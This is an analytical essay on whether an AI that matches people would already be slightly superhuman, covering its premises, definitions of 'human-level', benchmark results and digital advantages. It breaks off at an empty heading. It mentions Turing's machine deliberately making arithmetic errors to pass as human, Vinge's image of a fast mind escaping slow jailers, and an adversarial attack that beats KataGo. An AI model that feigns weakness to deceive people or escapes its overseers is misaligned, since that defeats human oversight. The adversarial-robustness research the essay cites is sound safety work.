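# Whether a human-level AI would have to be at least slightly superhuman

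## The argument, its premises and its terms

Human-level AI is the usual name for a machine that can do intellectual work about as well as people do. Much of the writing about its consequences concerns a runaway process in which the machine designs a better machine, which then designs a better one still. A smaller, prior question is whether a machine that had only just caught up with people would, in doing so, already have slightly surpassed them.

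A good financial analyst reads accounts, builds forecasts, notices when a chief executive is dodging a question and writes reports that her clients can follow. Suppose developers set out to build a machine that equals her, and it matches her at all of this except that it never forgets a figure. She vaguely remembers that margins fell a few years ago but has to look up when, while the machine remembers exactly. Most weeks this doesn't matter. But when a new forecast contradicts a footnote from six years ago, the machine catches it and she does not, which makes the machine slightly better than the analyst it was meant to equal.

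Forgetting figures is one weakness among many. People also miscalculate, hold only a few items in mind at once and make the same mistakes of reasoning over and over. A machine able to match people, so the argument goes, would be unlikely to share every one of these weaknesses, and would therefore come out ahead. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

- **P1.** Human thinking is a physical computation.
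- **P2.** That computation falls short of what is achievable, in known ways.
- **P3.** A machine that matched people overall would lack at least some of these flaws.
- **P4.** Lacking them would not cost the machine as much elsewhere.
- **P5.** There is room above human performance on the tasks that count.
- **Conclusion.** Such a machine would be at least weakly superhuman.

"Weakly superhuman" means no worse than the comparison group on any task considered and better on some, perhaps by a small margin. The comparison group is whoever the machine is up against: the median person, the best expert, or a team with tools. The choice matters even in the analyst's case, since an analyst with a searchable archive does not lose figures either. "Matched people overall" means here that the machine does at least as well as the comparison group on the tasks taken together, which lets it be ahead on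 some and behind on others. (On a stricter reading it must keep up on every single task, and then the conclusion is close to true by definition.)

P5 is on the list because people already do some tasks as well as they can be done. Any attentive adult can force a draw at noughts and crosses, and no intelligence can do better against that adult. A machine free of human flaws would gain nothing there, though it would gain something on tasks people do imperfectly, such as recalling six-year-old footnotes.

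### Why imperfection is not enough

The short version of the argument, that anything matching people must be better than them because people are imperfect, is invalid. For example, if people score 70 out of 100 on both remembering and judgement, and 100 is attainable on both, then people are imperfect and a better performer is conceivable, such as one scoring 71 and 70. But a machine that scores 70 on both matches people and is exactly as imperfect as they are. If only the average counts, a machine that scores 90 on remembering and 50 on judgement also matches people. It lacks a human flaw, but it is still not weakly superhuman, because people beat it at judgement.

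P3 rules out the machine that scores 70 and 70, and P4 rules out the one that scores 90 and 50. A list of human biases, however long, supports only P2, so it cannot replace either premise. The conclusion follows as stated only if P4 is read strictly, to mean that whatever the machine loses in exchange for its better memory does not push it below the human score on any task that counts. A machine that scores 90 and 65 has gained more than it lost, and most employers would prefer it, but it is still worse than people at one of the two tasks.

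People who accept "the argument" may be accepting any of three claims, which differ greatly in strength. The possibility claim is that minds better than human ones could exist. Given P1, one system that does what people do and remembers somewhat more would be enough to support it. The probability claim is that the first human-level AI, meaning one that matches people on the tasks taken together, will probably be better than they are in this weak sense. This is a forecast about engineering, so P3 and P4 need only be likely for the kinds of machine that people will actually build, and evidence about real machines bears on it directly.

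The necessity claim is that a human-level AI must be better than people. It requires P3 and P4 to hold for every machine that could match people, so one counterexample defeats it. An obvious candidate is a whole brain emulation, a hypothetical computer model that reproduces one person's brain closely enough to behave as it does. It would match that person's abilities at the same speed and forget the same things. Builders could also add human flaws on purpose. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) recommend this as a safety measure, surveying the limits of human memory, speed and reasoning and advising which to impose on a machine. Their reasoning also summarizes the main argument: an artificial general intelligence is not *a priori* subject to human computational and cognitive limits, so it could become a superintelligence unless people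 deliberately restrict it. "Could" is the right word, because if engineers can build a machine with human limits, matching people does not by itself entail exceeding them. The necessity claim then survives only if "human-level" is defined to exclude such machines.

All of this presupposes P1. Rejecting P1 means holding, as the physicist Roger Penrose does, that human thinking includes something no computation can reproduce. In that case, no digital computer would match people across the board, and the question of whether it would exceed them would not arise. The usual argument for that view relies on Gödel's theorem and related results in logic, which establish that for any given digital computer there are questions it will answer wrongly or never answer. Turing (1950) replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that nobody has proved that the human intellect is free of such limits,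 and that a person who catches one machine out has beaten only that machine, not all machines at once. This reply removes the best-known reason for thinking P1 false, though it doesn't establish P1.

### The known flaws

A computational flaw, in the sense of P2, is any way in which human thinking falls short of what could be achieved on a task. A standard example is the limited capacity of working memory, the handful of items a person can keep in mind while thinking. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, gave the span of immediate memory as seven digits. He reported a similar limit in judgements of pitch, where listeners could sort tones into only about six classes without error, however many different tones were played. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed a wide range of later data and put the real capacity at three to five chunks.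 A chunk is a unit that someone has learned to treat as a single item, such as a familiar date. Miller observed that people can break the limit, or at least stretch it, by recoding many items into a few chunks. A chess master or an accountant can therefore hold far more than four raw facts in mind, but only within the field where they have learned the chunks.

People are also slow, and they think about one thing at a time. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate the information throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. In their typing example, an advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second at 5 characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's throughput is about 10 bits per second. When the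 text is a random string, which the typist cannot predict, the typist types much more slowly.

Rates for other activities are similar. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first studies it for about 5.5 seconds, and since the cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, he takes in roughly 12 bits per second. The rates that Zheng and Meister collected run from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects at a glance, so "10" is better taken as an order of magnitude than as a constant. It also applies only to tasks with a clear standard of success, which excludes much of life. The senses gather something like a billion bits per second, about a hundred million times the rate of behavioural output, and Zheng and Meister regard that ratio as unexplained.

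Hardware comparisons support the same conclusion but are easier to misuse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Trazzi and Yampolskiy quote, compares a neuron's peak rate of about 200 hertz with a modern microprocessor's 2 gigahertz, which is ten million times higher. But clock speed is a poor guide to performance, and the brain does vastly more in parallel than a processor. Ten bits per second is a more informative figure because it measures what a person gets done.

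Forgetting is harder to reduce to one number because it depends so much on the material, but memory contests give an upper bound on what people can do with meaningless data. Zheng and Meister report that the record holder in one event studied pages of binary digits for five minutes and then correctly wrote down 1,467 of them, which would fill less than 200 bytes of a disk. Storage alone is now cheap. Trazzi and Yampolskiy put the cost of matching a generous estimate of the brain's whole capacity at most at about $50,000 in 2017 prices.

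Memory also involves recall, however. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good remarked that people sometimes remember the meaning of an exposition for a long time but seldom its wording, and that the "near magic" of human memory lies in recalling the right thing at the right moment. His remarks give some support to both sides. A machine that retains every figure has one human flaw fewer, but P4 depends on whether it can also find the relevant figure as readily as the analyst would.

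Biased reasoning is a different kind of flaw. A well-known example is the conjunction fallacy, made famous by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People who hear a description of a woman called Linda tend to judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the first probability can never exceed the second (P(A and B) ≤ P(A)). The error is also systematic, in that most people who make it err in the same direction. Averaging many people's guesses largely cancels random errors, as when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, but it does not remove a shared bias, so using a crowd instead of one person as the comparison group does not help. How far such errors reflect bad reasoning and how far they reflect the form of the question is open to dispute. Trazzi and Yampolskiy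 note that people predict better when they receive the same statistics as frequencies.

Some flaws on this list are easier for a machine to avoid than others. Turing distinguished errors of functioning, where a fault makes the machine depart from its design, from errors of conclusion, where the machine works as designed but produces a false statement. We should expect a machine that draws general conclusions from past cases to make errors of conclusion occasionally. Forgetting and slips in arithmetic look like errors of functioning, which good engineering can remove with little effort. The conjunction fallacy is an error of conclusion, so a machine could commit it even while working as designed, and P3 needs a separate argument for biases of this sort.

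### Where the idea came from

The idea that a machine might be too good to pass for human is as old as the imitation game, the best-known test of machine intelligence, which Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator puts typed questions to two hidden respondents and tries to tell the machine from the human. Turing conceded that the game might be unfair to the machine, since a man pretending to be a computer would be given away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. He also discussed a critic's claim that arithmetic would expose the machine "because of its deadly accuracy", and answered that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes. In one of his sample exchanges, a respondent pauses for about thirty seconds over 34957 plus 70764 and then gives an answer that is wrong by 100.

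Turing was defending the imitation game and did not argue that a human-level machine would exceed people. But his example is a small version of the analyst's case, because a machine that converses at the human level has to hide that it is better than people at arithmetic. Its advantage is limited to one narrow task, and the example has no bearing on what the machine might lack elsewhere.

Good went further in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. He was replying in part to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man when human brains were easier to make by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that if anyone could build one,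 then for double the cost the machine could be ultraintelligent. This claim is about a more expensive machine, and it leaves open whether the machine of ordinary intellect would itself have an edge. His remark about components is closer to the present argument. Neurons are unreliable and do not all last a lifetime, and the brain makes up for this with redundancy. Good wrote that a machine made of reliable parts would have an advantage and might not need as many operations per second as the brain performs. In this example, removing a human flaw also removes the need to compensate for it, which is what P4 requires, though one example from hardware is thin support for a premise about thinking in general.

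The terms most likely to cause confusion come from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He argues that the prisoner would find a way out within some years of the prisoner's own time. He calls a mind that is human in quality but much faster "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would be more than a sped-up human-equivalent mind. He illustrates the difference with a dog's mind, which would probably not arrive at a single human insight even if it ran at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time.

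The definition of "weakly superhuman" above differs from Vinge's. Under it, the analyst's machine may think at exactly her pace, and its only advantage may be remembering one extra footnote a year. Vinge's fast mind, running a million times faster than a human one, would do about nineteen thousand years of thinking in a week. It also satisfies the definition above, since a faster copy of a mind is no worse at any task and better wherever time is short, but it is an extreme case. Extra time would let it check its sums and look things up, but it would keep its other human flaws. If it had never learned to see what is wrong with its judgement of Linda, it would still misjudge her.

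Bostrom's terms describe something far above both the analyst's machine and a machine that merely matches people. He reserves "superintelligence" for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and he distinguishes three forms, which Trazzi and Yampolskiy quote. Speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", which is close to the kind Vinge called weak. Collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects whose combined performance vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

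Each of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence corresponds roughly to a different human limit: slow thought, the difficulty of combining many people's thinking, and the small working memory and biased judgement of one person. Removing one limit does not remove the others, which is why Trazzi and Yampolskiy warn that restricting a machine's hardware to human speed would not keep it at the human level, since it could still be superintelligent in quality. By the same reasoning, a machine with perfect recall and no other advantage over the analyst would be weakly superhuman at her job but very far from any of the three forms.

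## What "human-level" means, and when the claim is true by definition

Two people can agree about everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it is human-level. One wants it to equal people at every task, and the other is content if it equals them at most. On one view, the dispute over whether a human-level AI must be slightly superhuman is largely of this kind, and much of it disappears once both sides say what they mean. At least four readings are in use:

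- **Every task.** The machine does at least as well as people on each task considered.
- **On average.** Its scores, averaged over the tasks, are at least as high as people's.
- **Most tasks.** It does at least as well as people on more than half of the tasks and may fall short on the rest.
- **Indistinguishable.** It performs as a person does, flaws included.

The claim is nearly automatic on the every-task reading and false on the indistinguishable reading. The other two leave it open.

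### Where the definition decides

Grace (2015) makes the case for the every-task reading in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*. If a machine's skills develop independently and at different rates, then by the time the slowest one reaches the human level, others will be far past it. In her example, a "human-level" AI built in 2015 would have been much better than people at arithmetic. She concludes that the term is misleading because it suggests a machine on par with people, while the machine it describes would seem extremely superhuman to most of us. *Human-Level AI* (2014), a reference page from AI Impacts, the research project she wrote for, also predicts that the first human-level system will be superhuman in practice.

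On the every-task reading, a human-level machine is at least as good as people at every task, so being better at just one, such as arithmetic, makes it weakly superhuman. P4 is therefore unnecessary, because a machine whose strengths made it worse than people at other tasks would not count as human-level.

Some definitions make the claim true by requiring machines to be better than humans at every task. AI Impacts reports that surveys of AI researchers in 2016 and 2022 asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers".

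If "human-level" means matching humans at every task, the claim is still not quite true by definition. A whole brain emulation would not outperform the original brain at any task, and a program does not automatically have the skills of the hardware it runs on. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) points out that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could not do simple arithmetic reliably, even though it ran on chips that add without error. Developers can fix that by giving the model a calculator, and they have every reason to do so, which makes Grace's claim a good forecast.

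Whether a machine counts as human-level also depends on whether the definition includes price. AI Impacts asks whether a machine that reproduced human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year would be human-level. It would be if only the quality of its work counts, but not if it must also cost no more than a person, however good it is at arithmetic.

If "human-level" means indistinguishable from a human, by contrast, a human-level AI cannot be superhuman, because any advantage would disqualify it. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, imagines a company that unveils a human-level AI which cannot multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number. Its makers explain that most people can't do these things either. AI Impacts says that people usually don't mean this by the term. It also matters whether the flaws are real, since Turing's machine that gets sums wrong on purpose would only seem to have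 them.

### Five tasks, several verdicts

Suppose people score 100 on each of five tasks, and a machine scores 400, 120, 90, 60 and 30. Whether it is above or below the human level depends on the rule for combining the scores:

| Rule | Machine's result | Compared with people at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 140 | above |
| Geometric mean | 95 | slightly below |
| Median of the five scores | 90 | below |
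| Average, with every score capped at 100 | 76 | below |
| Harmonic mean | 69 | below |
| Worst score | 30 | far below |

The machine is human-level only on the average reading. It beats people at two of the five tasks, which is not most, and it is not weakly superhuman because people beat it at the other three. The necessity claim therefore fails on the average reading, since a machine can be well past the human average and still be worse than people at most things.

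If the developers raise the 90 to 100, the machine matches or beats people on three of the five tasks. That makes it human-level on the most-tasks reading, but people are still better at the other two. It is human-level on every task only when the 60 and the 30 also reach 100, giving scores of 400, 120, 100, 100 and 100. By then it is weakly superhuman, and it beats people by a wide margin on one task. This example illustrates Grace's argument, and it assumes that the developers did not lower the 400 while raising the other scores.

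The rules in the table differ in how far a strength can make up for a weakness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) covers most of them with one formula. For scores s₁ to sₙ and an exponent p, the overall score is ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p). This is the ordinary average at p = 1, the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the harmonic mean at p = −1. Lowering p makes a bad score harder to offset, and as p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the worst score. Fourati argues for some strictness because human abilities depend on one another; for example, reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs memory that lasts. That is a reasonable view of what makes a mind useful, but it doesn't determine which exponent to use.

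Another problem with the ordinary average is that it depends on the units. If the first task is arithmetic and the score is sums per minute, a pocket calculator might score a million on it and zero on the other four, for an average of 200,000, yet nobody would call it human-level. AI Impacts raises much the same difficulty for machines that are "competitive with a human". A company may pay more for a microscope than for a worker, but that is not evidence of the microscope's intelligence. An average is informative only if there is a limit on how much a single score can contribute.

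### Which humans

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a group mostly at Google DeepMind, uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. The group expects the first such system to be superhuman on many tasks already, because current models are superhuman in many respects and fall short mainly in generality. This is close to the probability claim but weaker, because a system could meet this definition and still do worse than the median person on some tasks, in which case it would not be weakly superhuman.

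Genewein and colleagues' definition of AGI draws on the levels that Morris and other Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a system at "Emerging", the lowest level with any general ability, as equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. "Competent", the level that Genewein and colleagues equate with AGI, means at least as good as the median skilled adult. "Expert" and "Virtuoso" mean the 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and "Superhuman" means better than everyone. The word "skilled" makes a large difference because the median adult in the world cannot translate a sentence from Finnish. A dictionary is better at that than the median adult, but much worse than the median person who knows Finnish.

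The five-task machine shows the same shift. Against someone who scores 60 on everything, it does at least as well on four of the five tasks, so it is comfortably human-level on most of them. Against specialists who each score 150 at their own task, it leads only on the task where it scores 400. If that task is arithmetic and the specialists can use a spreadsheet, it may not lead on any. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects more generally that definitions of AGI as performance above "human" leave that word unspecified, and finds that their apparent success depends on quietly choosing a favourable reference class.

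Even "the median person" has more uniform abilities than most real people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing machines on ten mental faculties, such as attention, memory and social cognition, and comparing them with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. One landmark in its scheme is a system that scores above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, about one person in a thousand (1 in 2¹⁰) would do the same. The true share is larger, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Still, if a machine scored at the median on all ten, someone with an ordinary mix of strengths and weaknesses would beat it on some faculties and lose to it on others.

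The composite is more misleading when the comparison is with experts. A machine that equalled the best surgeon at surgery, the best tax lawyer at tax law and so on would only tie with its comparison group on each task, but it would be more capable than any individual who has ever lived. *Taboo “human-level intelligence”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that if human-level means best at everything, no human has human-level intelligence.

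Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar for superintelligence, which they measure against organisations. The system must outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They fix the year because better tools raise the level of human performance. Without a restriction like this, people could in principle match any superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer.

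### How uneven real machines are

All of this would matter little if machines improved evenly, because the rules would then agree. They don't improve evenly. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, hold an AGI to the standard of a well-educated adult, whom it must at least equal in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They adapt tests that psychologists use on people and award up to 10 points for each of ten abilities. OpenAI's GPT-5 earned 57 points out of 100, against 27 for GPT-4:

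| Ability | GPT-5's score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 10 |
| Mathematics | 10 |
| General knowledge | 9 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 7 |
| Auditory processing | 6 |
| Working memory | 4 |
| Retrieval from long-term memory | 4 |
| Visual processing | 4 |
| Speed | 3 |
| Storage in long-term memory | 0 |

GPT-5's zero on memory storage matters for the analyst in the first section, whose imagined rival was a machine that never forgets a figure. The storage tests ask for such things as the ending of a novel draft the user shared the day before, and GPT-5 failed them all. Cheap disks had not given it a human kind of memory, let alone a better one. This is evidence against assuming that any machine will be free of forgetting, though the scores are old. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and developers have released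 much stronger models since those two.

The scoring also hides any superhuman ability, because a model can earn at most ten points for mathematics however good it is. A machine can therefore reach a total of 100 only by earning full marks on everything. This makes the threshold for AGI the every-task reading, even though the score looks like an average, so Grace's argument applies to it. By the time a machine earned its last few points for memory, it would probably have been far better than people at mathematics for some time.

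When Fourati applied his other rules to GPT-5's scores, he got 58 for the ordinary average (a point above the published total), 16 for the geometric mean and 0 for the harmonic mean. A single zero makes any geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces the zero with a very small number, and the 16 is partly an artefact of how small a number he picks.

Morris and colleagues compare machines with the spread of human scores. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 1.02 below it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Its average over the two tests was therefore above the human average, even though it did worse than people on the puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was above the human average on both, by 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations. Morris and colleagues offer these figures only to illustrate their method,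 and the two human groups differ. People who sit the AIME are already strong at mathematics, so scoring 1.99 standard deviations above their average is a larger achievement than doing the same against ordinary adults.

Unevenness can also appear within a single kind of task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes at a given success rate. In 2026, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more for a 50% success rate and about 3 hours for 80%. The first figure is a lower bound because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore cuts the horizon by a factor of at least five. Skilled people also fail at long tasks, so deciding which horizon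 is "human-level" requires their success rates at each length as well as their times.

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows how much an AI's measured ability can depend on which tools we count as part of it. The benchmark puts an AI into unfamiliar games without instructions, and the AI must work out the rules and the goal for itself (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reports two scores for the model. Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness, the software that connects it to the games and lets it keep notes, and 99.9% with an adapter that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels.

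Much of the press compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected this, including in its own coverage. Sol had used the standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%. By July, Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, yet it scored low on these games, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model got past the first level with the standard harness, but Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's own. Neither harness is obviously the correct one. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including built-in tools, but concede that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

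### A champion with a blind spot

The program KataGo plays Go far better than any human professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it, and this attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attacker won by getting KataGo to build a ring of connected stones and then surrounding the ring, not by playing good Go. KataGo treated the stones as safe until it was too late to save them. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help.

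Go is a good setting for trying to fix the weakness, since the rules are simple and programs can train without limit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found that the weakness remained in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, then tried three defences: more training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, most of which used new versions of the same encirclement.

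A human champion would not lose to this trick, so a machine can beat every champion and still have a flaw that no champion has. This exposes a gap between P3 and the conclusion, because a list of human flaws that a machine lacks, however long, leaves out the flaws peculiar to the machine. Those have to be counted under P4, as disadvantages, and they may be hard to see in advance, since years of play against strong opponents had not revealed this one.

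### Whether intelligence has a scale at all

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argues that intelligence has many dimensions rather than a single scale, and that different minds are strong on different dimensions. He concludes that "smarter than humans" means nothing. If he is right, the claim that a human-level AI would be slightly superhuman is neither true nor false.

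A related objection is that people are not general thinkers, which would make them a poor standard for general intelligence. Yampolskiy gathers examples from François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun. Chollet points out that people can usually find a short route through a set of points but do badly when asked for the longest one, worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest point. LeCun imagines a surgeon who shuffles the million or so fibres of an infant's optic nerve. The shuffled signal would carry the same information, but LeCun is sure the child would never learn to see as well as other people.

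Yampolskiy concludes from such cases that a truly general intelligence, one able to learn anything that any agent can learn, would be a superintelligence. Replacing "human-level" with "general" is another way to make the claim true by definition. He distinguishes the two, however, and says that a machine restricted to human abilities would be human-level without being general.

If we compare machines and people task by task, "better than humans" can have a clear meaning without a single scale of intelligence. To call a machine weakly superhuman, we need to know only which performance is better on each task, so we don't have to decide how to weigh arithmetic against tact. For example, a machine that scores 71 and 70 on two tasks is better than people who score 70 on both, under any sensible way of combining the scores.

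The method needs a stated range of tasks, and that range can't include every possible task. Chollet, in a passage Yampolskiy quotes, cites the no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that any two optimisation methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. So no method can be weakly superior to another across all of them, because being better on some problems and worse on none would give it a higher average. Chollet adds that the problems that matter in our universe are nothing like an even sample of all possible ones. The claim is then about tasks people care about, which is a fair restriction if everyone states it openly.

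Kelly is still right that comparing machines with people task by task often doesn't settle which is better. The machine with scores from 400 down to 30 is neither better nor worse than people in this sense, and neither was GPT-5. The same problem can arise within a single task. AI Impacts imagines machines that replace all hairdressers by offering haircuts that are slightly worse in some respects but much cheaper. Judges who disagree about the haircuts will disagree about whether the machines or the hairdressers are better. One commenter on *Taboo "human-level intelligence"* suggests that systems neither plainly below nor plainly above people in general ability may never exist, because machines could remain obviously subhuman at some things and superhuman at others throughout their development.

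The number of tasks also matters. If a machine has a 95% chance of matching people on any given task, independently of the others, it has a 77% chance of matching them on all of five tasks, but only an 8% chance on all of fifty. Real abilities are not independent, so the probability would fall less steeply, but a longer and more finely divided list would still make it harder to match people on every task. KataGo is superhuman at "playing Go against professionals", but if the list also includes "playing Go against someone who knows about the ring of stones", it is no longer human-level on every task. Combining the tasks into an overall score would avoid this problem, but it would require an exchange rate between different abilities, which Kelly denies exists.

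## The case that a machine matching humans would exceed them

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, argues that although a machine could in principle improve to exactly the human level and then stop, this would be too much of a coincidence, whichever tasks we use for the comparison. On his account, people are the first species to have crossed the threshold for science and rapid cultural growth. We find ourselves just above that threshold because nobody below it could ask about their own level of intelligence, and nothing in our past suggests that evolution had reached a ceiling. Even if it had, the ceiling would apply to natural selection working on neurons, while programmers use different materials and methods. He concludes that machines could remain well below people or well above them, but would not stay level with them for long.

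His argument is about where machines end up, and it doesn't show what the first one to match people would be like. A car accelerating from rest to 200 kilometres an hour is, at some moment, doing exactly 70. The coincidence would also be less surprising if something kept machines near the human level, such as learning from human examples.

Yudkowsky also sees no grounds for expecting an AI to have a human balance of abilities, because brains and computers differ so much in hardware and construction. If he is right, P3 is very likely true, since a machine with different strengths would lack some human weaknesses. P4 doesn't follow, because the machine could have new weaknesses. The case therefore needs advantages that a machine could have without giving up much, and its supporters have compiled long lists of them.

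### What a computer could add to a mind

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, lists advantages in hardware, self-improvement and co-operation, along with handicaps in human reasoning. Genewein and colleagues give a similar list of digital advantages and point out that all of them grow as computers improve. Yudkowsky cautions that a mind running on a computer doesn't automatically have the computer's strengths. A computer never gets bored or loses its place in a long calculation, but an AI might do both, just as a person doesn't have the traits of a single cell.

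The best-known advantage is speed. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares signal speeds as well as clock rates, according to Joseph Carlsmith's summary, quoted by AI Impacts (2022). Nerve signals travel at some hundreds of metres per second, and optical signals about a million times faster. At 300 metres per second, a nerve signal takes half a millisecond to cross a 15-centimetre brain, while light crosses a 100-metre hall in a third of a microsecond. A machine could therefore be as large as a warehouse and still pass signals between its parts faster than a brain can, whereas the skull and the body's energy supply limit a brain's size.

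A rough calculation shows how much the brain's parallelism can make up for its slow neurons. Yudkowsky counts about 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons. If each one passed on 200 signals a second, a neuron's peak rate, the brain would handle 2 × 10^16 signals a second. A single 2-gigahertz processor that does one thing per cycle is ten million times faster at each step, but it completes ten million times fewer steps in total. Neurons mostly fire well below their peak rate and computers contain many processors, so neither figure is a fair measure of ability.

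A fast clock helps with work that has to happen in order. According to Trazzi and Yampolskiy, the brain needs up to a tenth of a second to process a complex image. Its cells can fire at most about 20 times in a row in that time, so the brain must do most of the work in parallel. A 2-gigahertz processor gets 200 million cycles in the same time. It can simulate a parallel device one part at a time, though this uses up its speed. Yudkowsky points out that a brain can't do the reverse, because it can't turn billions of slow cells into one fast one. He thinks a machine could do simple, routine reasoning far faster than more demanding thought, and that its demanding thought would be faster than a person's only with enough hardware or a good enough design.

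Sotala suggests that extra parallel hardware could work like a larger working memory, though it may not make a mind faster. The machine could follow more lines of thought at once and weigh more considerations in a single decision. Our analyst can keep about four chunks in mind, so she checks a forecast against her old reports a few facts at a time. A machine that could attend to ten years of reports at once would notice a conflict between two footnotes that she never considers together. Genewein and colleagues note that current language models can take in several books within seconds. But taking in text is not the same as reasoning about all of it, and GPT-5 did much worse on tests of working memory than on tests of reading.

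Exact copying does not make any one machine more intelligent, but it changes what a group of machines can do. Sotala observes that people typically need two or three decades before they can do productive work, and that raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years. A copy of a trained machine costs only the hardware it runs on, and it starts with everything the original knew. Copies can also attempt the same problem separately. If each has an independent 50% chance of solving it, and someone can recognise a correct solution, ten copies will find one 99.9% of the time.

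Identical copies tend to fail together. A thousand copies of KataGo would all misjudge the same ring of stones, much as averaging many people's judgments does not remove an error they share. Yudkowsky also thinks numbers are a poor substitute for quality. He writes that six people have a fair advantage over one person, but one person has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees.

Machines of the same design can also share what they learn. People pass on experience mainly through speech and writing, which are slow and lose much of the detail. Genewein and colleagues describe copies that replay one another's recorded experience, or pool the adjustments each would make to itself in training. If a thousand copies of the analyst's machine each followed ten companies, every copy could soon know ten thousand companies. They acknowledge that replay has limits, since a record of what someone else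 did and saw doesn't always show what one's own actions would cause. Sotala also imagines minds trading finished skills, but this would work only if a skill can be separated from the rest of the mind.

Editing might be the most powerful advantage, but it is also the most doubtful. A machine or its developers could try changes on thousands or even millions of copies, test the copies at length and delete any that hadn't improved. They could remove boredom or add a new sense. Yudkowsky compares a human programmer to a blind painter who works one pixel at a time, and suggests that an AI with a built-in sense for code could beat people at programming before it matched them overall.

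This assumes that someone can find changes that help. Sotala expects finding them to be slow and difficult if intelligence is a collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it. He also warns that a mind with access to its own motives might damage itself. For example, it could relieve its stress about friends dying by giving itself the delusion that they are always alive.

More speed and more copies support P4 much better than a larger memory or edited motives do. Speed and copies require extra hardware, but they leave the mind itself unchanged, so they don't make it worse at anything. A mind with a larger memory or edited motives is a different mind, which could be worse at something else. Genewein and colleagues mention one way this might happen, citing N. Lawrence's argument that people form deep, abstract models of the world because they can take in and give out so little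 information. A machine without that limit may never learn to form such models, although training on human data seems to give current systems at least some of them.

### An emulation with every human flaw

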